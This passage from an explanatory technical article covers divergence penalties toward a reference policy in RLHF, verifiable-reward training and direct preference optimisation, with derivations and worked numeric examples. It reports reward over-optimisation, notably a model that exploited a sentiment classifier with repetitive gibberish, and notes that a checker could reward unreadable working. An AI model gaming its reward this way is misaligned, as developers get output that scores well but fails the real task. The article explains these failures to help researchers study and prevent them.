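# Divergence penalties toward a reference policy in reinforcement learning and preference fine-tuning

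## What the penalty measures and how it adds up over a trajectory

A divergence penalty toward a reference policy is a term in a reinforcement learning objective that lowers the system's score when its behaviour departs from that of another version of the system, usually an earlier one kept frozen during training. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives rewards, and training raises the probability of the actions that earned more. Developers of language models apply it to a model that can already write and follow instructions, and unchecked pursuit of reward can ruin those abilities. The size of the penalty depends on a divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive when they differ. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951.

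### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The model samples a token and appends it to the text, and the longer text is the next state. It repeats this until it produces an end marker. The prompt and the response together form a trajectory. If the model calls a calculator, the trajectory also includes the calculator's output.

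Where the reward comes from depends on the method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between alternative responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score for the finished answer is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is 408 and returns 1 or 0. The reference policy is usually the model as it stood just before this stage. With $\pi$ for the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, $\tau$ for a trajectory and $R$ for its reward, the training procedure maximises

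$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{\pi}\,\|\,P^{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $P^{\pi}$ and $P^{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two policies assign to whole trajectories, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from the reference policy are penalized. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens.

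An early experiment showed why such a term is needed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. In one experiment, the reward was the output of a sentiment classifier they had fitted to Amazon reviews. Without a penalty, the trained model answered every sample prompt with the same string, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. This is a clear case of over-optimisation, because the proxy reward, which training optimises, was close to its maximum while the true reward, a readable and cheerful continuation, was very low. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists other symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and mathematical reasoning that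 reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. He also reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty to a reference.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for several reasons. A reward model is trained on samples from the original model, so its scores mean little for very different text, and the penalty keeps the policy near text for which the scores are meaningful. The penalty also encourages variety in the output. In the style tasks, it helped define the task as well, because the labellers judged only tone and the researchers relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and relevant to the passage. These reasons carry different weight in RLVR. The answer 408 is correct however the policy arrives at it, so the checker remains accurate however far the policy moves from the original model, at least on this question. But the checker also gives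 no credit for the text before the answer, so a policy could earn full reward with working that nobody can read.

### Two ways to measure a difference

In a single state $s$, the penalty compares the two policies' probabilities for the next action:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

This penalty is the reverse KL. It is the average logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference's, with each token weighted by its probability under the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference gave the token "408" a probability of 0.5 and the trained policy gives it 0.9, the log ratio for that token is $\ln 1.8$, or 0.59 nats. Tokens that have become less likely have negative log ratios, but the weighted average is never below zero.

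The forward KL swaps the two policies, averaging $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over actions sampled from the reference. Papers differ on the names. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses "forward" for the formula displayed above, so readers should check which policy comes first. The forward and reverse KL can differ greatly. If the reference gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5, the reverse KL is 1.61 nats and the forward KL is 0.64. If the reference is even and training moves the policy to 0.99 and 0.01, the two values swap. The reverse KL is therefore larger when training makes a rare action common than when it nearly eliminates an action that the reference took half the time. If the reference gives an action zero probability, any policy that sometimes takes that action has an infinite reverse KL. *From Approximation to Emergence*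 (2026) describes this as making the response impossible for the regularised policy.

Total variation is simpler:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})(s)=\tfrac12\sum_{a}\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\right|.$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a small KL guarantees a small total variation. The KL can still be infinite when the total variation is small, because the policy only has to give a tiny probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference. The section on choosing a divergence covers others, such as chi-squared, which grows with the square of the probability ratio.

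### Why KL adds up

Both formulas above concern one state. The objective concerns whole trajectories, and for KL an exact rule leads from one to the other.

Write out the probability of a trajectory with $T$ actions. The environment supplies a first state with probability $p(s_0)$. After that the policy picks an action and the environment supplies the next state, over and over:

$$P^{\pi}(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

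The reference has the same expression with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\pi$. If both policies face the same environment, every factor $p$ appears in both and cancels when one expression is divided by the other. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P^{\pi}(\tau)}{P^{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Now average over trajectories from the trained policy. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions, by definition. On the right, hold the state $s_t$ fixed and average over the action: what results is the per-step reverse KL in that state. Averaging over the states that the trained policy reaches at step $t$, a distribution written $d_t^{\pi}$, gives the chain rule:

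$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{\pi}\,\|\,P^{\text{ref}})=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d_t^{\pi}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})(s_t)\right].$$

The identity holds even when each token depends on all earlier ones, as in a language model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses it to connect two descriptions of RLHF. One treats the whole response as a single action and applies the penalty once, while the other treats every token as an action with its own penalty. Without discounting, the total penalty is the same in both.

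The cancelled factors matter once a model uses tools. If the policy sends "17*24" to a calculator, the environment produces the tokens that come back. The policy and the reference may well assign those tokens different probabilities, but neither probability is part of the trajectory's true likelihood, so an implementation that sums log ratios over the calculator's output adds terms that don't belong in the penalty. The environment's factors cancel only if the environment is the same for both policies. If the reference would have used a different version of the tool, for example, the penalty needs further terms for the difference between environments.

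The averaging deserves equal attention. A state that the policy seldom reaches contributes little, however differently the two policies act there. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a proof that no bound on the summed KL can control the worst single step. Their construction has one context that occurs with probability $p$, a divergence of 1 nat there and none elsewhere. The sum is $p$, which can be as small as one likes, while the maximum stays at 1. They average over the policy that generates the samples and put it first in the KL, but the construction works equally well for the reverse KL to a reference. Suppose a policy behaves like its reference except on one prompt in a million, where its response is 20 nats away. That departure adds 0.00002 nats to the average penalty.

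### Why total variation does not

Take the plainest possible case. There are two actions, and the reference picks each with probability 0.5 at every step. The trained policy picks the first with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.4, also at every step, for 100 steps. The reverse KL per step is

$$0.6\ln 1.2+0.4\ln 0.8\approx 0.0201\ \text{nats},$$

and the chain rule makes the trajectory value 100 times that, or 2.01 nats. Since $e^{2.01}\approx 7.5$, a typical trajectory from the trained policy is about seven and a half times as probable under that policy as under the reference.

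The total variation per step is 0.1. Summing it over 100 steps gives 10, but total variation is at most 1. The order of the actions carries no information about which policy produced them, so the exact value for the trajectory depends only on the distribution of $k$, the number of times the first action is taken. This count is binomial with 100 trials and success probability 0.6 under the trained policy and 0.5 under the reference. A trajectory is more probable under the trained policy when $1.2^{k}\,0.8^{100-k}>1$, which holds for $k\ge 56$. The probability that $k\ge 56$ is 0.821 under the trained policy and 0.136 under the reference, so the total variation is their difference, 0.685 to three places. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other lengths.

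| Steps | Sum of per-step KL (= trajectory KL, in nats) | Sum of per-step total variation | Trajectory total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 1 | 0.256 |
| 100 | 2.014 | 10 | 0.685 |
| 1,000 | 20.136 | 100 | above 0.99 |

The sum is always an upper bound on the trajectory total variation. Suppose the two policies run side by side with shared random numbers. As long as they have taken the same actions, they are in the same state, and the draws can be arranged so that they choose different actions at the next step with probability no greater than the per-step total variation there. The probability that they have diverged at any point is then at most the sum of these per-step probabilities, and the trajectory total variation cannot exceed the probability that they have diverged. For the same reason, the bound is loose. In the example, it reaches 1 after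 ten steps, when the true value is about a quarter, and gives no information from then on because total variation never exceeds 1.

No cleverer formula in the per-step values can repair this. Consider two policies that each differ from their reference by a total variation of 0.001 at every one of 100 steps. One shifts an even choice to 0.501 and 0.499, and its trajectory value is 0.008. The other has a reference that never takes a certain action, and takes it itself once in a thousand steps. Its trajectory value is the chance that the action turns up at least once, $1-0.999^{100}$, or 0.095. That is twelve times as much from identical per-step figures, because one use of the forbidden action gives the policy away while a slight bias has to build up against noise. (The summed reverse KL separates the two cases rather violently: 0.0002 nats in the first, infinity in the second.)

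Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves how wide this gap has to be for independent steps. The total variation distance over the whole trajectory is at most the sum of the per-step distances and, up to a constant factor, at least the square root of the sum of their squares. In the worst case, any upper and lower bounds that use only the per-step distances must differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ steps. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) states that the distance "does not tensorise, even approximately". Penalizing total variation at each token is therefore well defined, but the sum of those penalties is not the distance between the two policies' distributions over responses, so the section on choosing a divergence has to treat the two as separate proposals.

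### What discounting changes

Reinforcement learning often weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. If the penalty is discounted this way, the chain rule no longer applies in its plain form, and the summed penalty no longer equals the divergence between the trajectory distributions. In the two-action example with $\gamma=0.99$, the hundredth step has a weight of 0.37 and the discounted sum is 1.28 nats, although the divergence is still 2.01 nats.

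If the episode stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, whichever policy is in charge, then step $t$ takes place with probability $\gamma^t$, and the discounted sum is exactly the KL divergence between the two policies' trajectories. Discounting is useful for a task with no natural end, where a constant divergence of 0.02 nats per step would otherwise accumulate without limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, the sum levels off at about 2 nats.

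Discounting suits language models poorly. At the same discount, the last token of a 4,096-token response would have a weight of about $10^{-18}$. The policy could change the end of a long answer with almost no penalty, and a reward that arrives with the last token would shrink by the same factor. Ziegler and colleagues set $\gamma=1$, and Brown and colleagues write that they will only ever use that value in RLHF. The penalty on a response is then the full divergence, so it grows with length. At the same divergence per token, a response ten times as long receives ten times the penalty.

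### Closeness to a fixed reference and closeness to the last update

People confuse the reference penalty with a second kind of restraint, which keeps each update small. Both appear in the same training runs, often in the same formula.

The reason lies in how policy optimisation uses data. The training procedure samples trajectories from the current policy, here $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and uses them to estimate how a changed policy would fare. The estimate is good only for policies close to $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Schulman and colleagues, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), made this precise. If $\eta$ is the expected return, $L$ the estimate from old samples, $\epsilon$ the size of the largest advantage (how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state) and $\alpha$ the largest total variation between old and new policy in any state, then

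$$L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ 4\gamma\,\epsilon\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2}.$$

The right-hand side is the most by which the estimate can overstate the new policy's return, so an update that raises $L$ by more than that is sure to be an improvement. The resulting algorithm, TRPO, replaces the worst-case distance with an average, which is easier to compute. In the form given in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016), the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})$ over visited states must not exceed a limit $\delta$. The policies within this limit form the trust region. The old policy comes first in this divergence, the reverse of the order in the reference penalty.

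Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, usually replaces the constraint with clipping. It computes the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ for each sampled action, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. Once $\rho$ passes, say, 1.2 for an action with a positive advantage, raising it further does not improve the objective. This does not cap the ratio, since updates driven by other tokens can still push it past the threshold.

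Brown and colleagues give a variant of PPO in which both restraints stand next to each other. With $\hat A$ for the estimated advantage and $\lambda$ for the weight on the update term, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\rho\,\hat A-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

When training converges, successive policies coincide and the $\lambda$ term vanishes. The $\lambda$ term therefore affects how training reaches the final policy but not what that policy is, at least in an idealised run that finds the best policy. The $\beta$ term remains and changes which policy maximises the objective.

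A trust region limits the size of each update but not the total drift from the original policy. In the earlier example of an even choice between two actions, suppose every update raises the first action's probability by 0.01. No single update exceeds 0.0006 nats, so a trust region of that size permits them all. After 40 updates, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy's divergence from the original is 0.37 nats per step, or 37 nats over a 100-step trajectory. Only the reference penalty measures this accumulated drift, so it is unhelpful that *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it a "trust-region penalty". The two do coincide if training replaces the reference with the newest policy after every update, because the penalty then limits only the update.

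Li and colleagues describe two further problems with the trust region in large-scale language model training. First, the software that generates responses and the software that computes updates use different numerical routines, so they assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, and there is some divergence to control before any learning takes place. Second, the classical guarantee is useless for long responses. With 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 for a reward that cannot exceed 1. Their best bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with additional information about total variation, but both are still above the maximum reward at those values. They propose discarding every response that contains a token outside the limit.

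### Origins

Control theory penalised departures from a default policy before the idea was applied to language models. In KL control, which Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik developed between 2007 and 2012, an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note in a melody, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and fine-tuned another copy with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ and subtracts the KL divergence between whole sequences, so $c$ has the same role as $\beta$. They stated explicitly that hand-written rewards should be only partly trusted. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than those of the original network, and when the method was used to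 generate drug-like molecules, a larger share of the outputs was chemically valid.

Jaques and colleagues also distinguished a fixed reference from a moving one. One of the earlier algorithms they built on used the policy from the previous iteration as the prior, and it still solved the original, unpenalised problem in cautious steps. They instead kept the prior fixed to preserve what the network had learned from data.

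Their comparison of methods, together with a test by Ziegler and colleagues, shows what each part of the penalty does. Reverse KL splits in two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\right],$$

where $H$, the entropy, measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. The simplest method in *Sequence Tutor* rewards actions that the prior finds likely and leaves the entropy out. The best policy under that objective is deterministic, one fixed continuation for each beginning, which is no use for composing varied music. Ziegler and colleagues tried the opposite omission in their sentiment experiment. They dropped the reference and kept a bonus for entropy, and the model produced slightly more varied gibberish ("Love this ride instantly") with the same near-perfect score.

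Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty from Jaques's work and applied it to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model, using a reward model trained on human choices. They subtracted $\beta$ times the log ratio for the entire response from the reward. For summaries, they fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset. For the style tasks, they varied $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence, which was 10 nats for positive sentiment. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so this allowed about 0.4 nats per token, about twenty times the per-step departure in the two-action example.

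## The policy that the objective asks for, and its use in preference fine-tuning

The objective from the previous section, expected reward minus β times the reverse KL, has an exact solution. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a complete response and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

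Since $r=\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}.$$

This would be a KL divergence times $-\beta$, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Their sum is $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

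$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In terms of this distribution, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is its score.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

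$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimal policy depends only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward does not change it. If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property as its ideal for reinforcement learning with a checker, because unusual correct solutions stay as common relative to the usual ones as they were before training.

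With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula also shows how much training can improve on a weak reference policy. Suppose the reference solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The optimal policy solves it 60% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. If the reference never solves the problem, the optimal policy never does either, whatever the value of β.

The formula describes the optimal policy among all possible distributions. A real network may be unable to represent that policy, and training usually stops well before reaching it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that many training runs have no explicit penalty. They still use the formula to model such runs, arguing that a policy that starts at the reference and is trained only briefly will usually stay close to it.

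### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 under the reference. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is also the rarest. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by $1$, $e$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing these by their sum, 1.219, gives the second row of the table.

| Policy | First response (reward 0) | Second (reward 1) | Third (reward 2) | Expected reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
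|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1.94 | 4.2 |

At β = 1 the policy stays very close to the reference, but at β = 0.2 it almost never gives the response that the reference gives 90% of the time. The multiplier for the third response, $\exp(2/\beta)$, is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.2.

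Even at β = 0.2, the optimal policy does not always give the third response. Always giving it would raise expected reward by another 0.065, but it would also raise the divergence from 4.22 to 4.61 nats, increasing the penalty by 0.077.

The exponential magnifies errors in the reward just as it magnifies real differences. If a reward model overrates a response by one point, the odds of that response rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. The argument for chi-squared preference optimisation, below, starts from this fact.

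### The same optimum, one token at a time

A language model needs a probability for each next token, and getting one from the formula requires some account of what lies ahead. Let the value $V$ of a finished response be its reward. For an unfinished text $s$, define

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\left(\frac{V(s,a)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\left(\frac{V(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

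where $(s,a)$ is the text with token $a$ appended. The recursion runs backwards from finished responses to the prompt. The usual name for $V$ is the soft value, because it lies between the average reward that the reference would go on to earn and the highest reward still within reach. A large β brings it close to the average, and a small β close to the maximum.

Multiplying these token probabilities along a response gives the same policy as before. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values remain. The product is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left((r(x,y)-V(x))/\beta\right)$, which matches the earlier policy because the value of the prompt alone, $V(x)$, equals $\beta\log Z(x)$.

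Suppose the first of the three earlier responses begins with token A, and the other two begin with token B and then split. The reference policy picks B 10% of the time. Its average reward after B is 1.1, but at β = 0.2 the soft value is 1.55, because the optimal policy favours the better continuation. The optimal policy therefore picks B with probability 0.996.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the ordinary average instead. They train a separate network to predict the reward that the frozen reference would earn from any partial text, and use its predictions to reweight the next-token probabilities during generation. In the example, this rule picks B with probability 0.965 and achieves an objective of 1.082, compared with 1.092 for the true optimum. The gap is small here, but it shows that applying the penalty one token at a time, while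 leaving the rest of the response to the reference, is a different problem. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF.

Brown and colleagues use the exact relation for training. They write the value of choosing a token as β times its log ratio plus the soft value of the text so far, and fit that sum to observed returns by least squares. Raising a token's estimated value therefore also raises its probability. On summarisation and dialogue, their method optimised the penalised objective about as well as PPO, and a language model acting as judge preferred its responses.

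When a tool returns random output, $V(s,a)$ must be an average over its possible outputs. The formula for whole trajectories then fails because it would also raise the probability of lucky tool outputs, which the policy cannot control.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In their derivation, each response counts as "optimal" with probability $\exp(r)$, which requires rewards of zero or less. At β = 1, the penalised objective is a lower bound on the log probability that a response is optimal. Raising that bound is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior with the closest distribution from a manageable family.

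In one case the reading is literal. Let the reward be the log probability, according to some classifier, that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, $\pi^*$ is exactly the distribution of the reference's texts given that they are inoffensive. At β = 0.2, the formula raises the classifier's probability to the fifth power, so a text with a probability of 0.5 receives a weight of 0.03. That would be right if five independent judges had each given the same verdict. With one classifier, it counts a single verdict five times. (Something similar happens when developers take the trained policy as a new reference and train again on the same reward: the second optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(2r/\beta)$.)

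The Bayesian view explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be true even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration. The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A developer could approximate a posterior by sampling from a frozen model and discarding unacceptable responses, or by training a policy with reinforcement learning. The target doesn't have to involve an exponential either. To ban curse words, a developer can give weight 0 to any text that contains one and weight 1 to the rest, which leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted texts unchanged.

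But Bayes' rule does not guarantee that its inputs are correct. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, though they list its weaknesses, from adversarial examples to annotators who disagree with each other. Exponentiating the reward to turn it into evidence is a convention. They also concede that their account offers little help with choosing hyperparameters, the obvious one being β, and that it does not explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

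They also doubt that reinforcement learning is an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while a method that is not reinforcement learning, and minimises a different divergence to the target, gives comparable results. This supports the claim that the target distribution accounts for much of the result, but it is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning. The penalised objective is still an expected reward once the log ratio is included in the reward, and a model that calls tools makes a sequence of decisions in an environment it only partly controls.

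### From the optimum to direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning of RLHF with a single supervised loss. Their method, DPO, solves the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

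This is of little use by itself, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses.

Human choices, however, depend only on comparisons. The standard model of them, due to Bradley and Terry (1952), makes the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ equal to $\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. The probability of the human choice now depends only on two policies. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown optimum and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

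$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,h(y_w)-\beta\,h(y_l)\right)\right],\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $h$ is the log ratio, and the average runs over the recorded pairs.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the optimum's log ratio is 1.80 for the third response and −0.20 for the first. Consistent with the algebra, these differ by 2, which is the difference between the two responses' rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would therefore choose the third response over the first 88% of the time.

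Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log ratio the implicit reward, and they prove that this form can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. This sigmoid starts at one half, grows when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly, and shrinks as the preferred response's implicit reward pulls further ahead. Without the weight, the language model could degenerate. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better.

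The smaller the coefficient β, the further the policy must move from the reference to represent the same human judgement. To express an 88% preference, for example, the two log ratios must differ by $2/\beta$, which is 2 nats at β = 1 and 20 nats at β = 0.1.

### Why the log ratio in DPO is not a KL penalty

According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL constraint enters DPO only implicitly, through the reference model. The derivation uses a KL penalty, but the loss does not contain one. Reverse KL averages the log ratio of the current policy to the reference over the current policy's own samples. DPO instead computes this log ratio for two stored responses, usually generated by an earlier model, and uses only the difference between the two values.

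In the three-response example, if the dataset consists of 50 pairs sampled from the reference, there is a 0.37 probability that the third response appears in none of them. In that case, the loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probability for the second response to its probability for the first. At β = 0.2, the correct ratio is 14.8, and both policies below have it.

| Policy | First response | Second | Third | DPO loss on the data | Reverse KL (nats) |
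|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.063 | 0.927 | 0.010 | lowest possible | 2.0 |
| Q | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.950 | lowest possible | 4.3 |

Policy Q gives 95% of its probability to the third response, which nobody has judged, and it gives the preferred response less probability than the reference did. The DPO loss is the same for Q as for P. A KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples would distinguish them, because 95% of the samples from Q would be the third response, each with a log ratio of 4.6.

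The loss also doesn't push the policy towards Q. If every response had its own adjustable score, training on the first two would leave the third's score unchanged. But a neural network shares its parameters across all responses, so an update on one pair shifts the probabilities of many other responses, and the loss has no term to correct those shifts. Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, so the lost probability must have gone to responses outside the data.

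When each pair has a single label, no finite gap between the two log ratios minimizes the loss. The term $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$ keeps falling as the gap widens, so a sufficiently flexible network can always lower the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability closer to zero. The value of β affects how fast this happens. Repeated labels that sometimes disagree would make the best gap finite, but most datasets have one label per pair.

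Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the pairs as the reference. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference on the preferred responses. This brings the reference closer to the data at the start of training but does not reduce later drift.

### Token-level versions

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured part of this drift. For each stored response, they added up the full divergence between the two next-token distributions at every prefix, a sum they call the sequential KL. On IMDb film reviews, DPO made this sum grow much faster for rejected responses than for preferred ones.

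Their remedy is to build the divergence into the loss. They start from a token-level objective in which the reference completes the response, as in controlled decoding, so its optimum is not the one derived at the start of this section. For that objective, the advantage of a token is β times its log ratio plus β times the forward KL at that prefix. Adding these up over both responses and applying the Bradley–Terry model gives

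$$-\log\sigma\left(u-\beta\left[D_{\text{seq}}(y_l)-D_{\text{seq}}(y_w)\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss and $D_{\text{seq}}$ is the sequential forward KL along a response. The signs deserve attention. The loss falls when the divergence along the rejected response shrinks, but it also falls when the divergence along the preferred response grows. It evens out the imbalance that the IMDb measurements showed and is not a penalty on total drift. Zeng and colleagues report a better balance between alignment and diversity than with DPO on sentiment and dialogue tasks.

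This divergence covers the whole vocabulary at each prefix, so it captures any shift in probability to tokens that are missing from the data. But the prefixes come from stored responses, so if the policy departs from those responses at the third token, the loss does not measure its choices from the fourth token onwards.

Later variants change how far the policy may move from the reference at each position. *Se-DPO* (2026) uses a coefficient $\beta_t$ that differs from token to token. Where $\beta_t$ is small, the position counts for more in the comparison and the policy may move further from the reference. Solving for the reward at each position leaves a constant that depends on the preceding text. *Se-DPO* notes that this constant does not affect the relative contributions of tokens within a response. This is weaker than the cancellation in DPO, because the preceding text differs between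 two responses to the same prompt, and so do the constants.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenRatio* that most token-level methods only split a comparison of whole responses into steps, which does not ensure that the policy is optimal at each prefix. They instead assume a Bradley–Terry model for the next token and match probability ratios under it, and they report better quality, more stable training and more varied output than strong baselines. However, people compared only complete responses, so the token-level preferences are assumed.

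### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Another repair keeps the fixed dataset but changes the divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL is too weak. The argument is based on coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses the trained policy will give.

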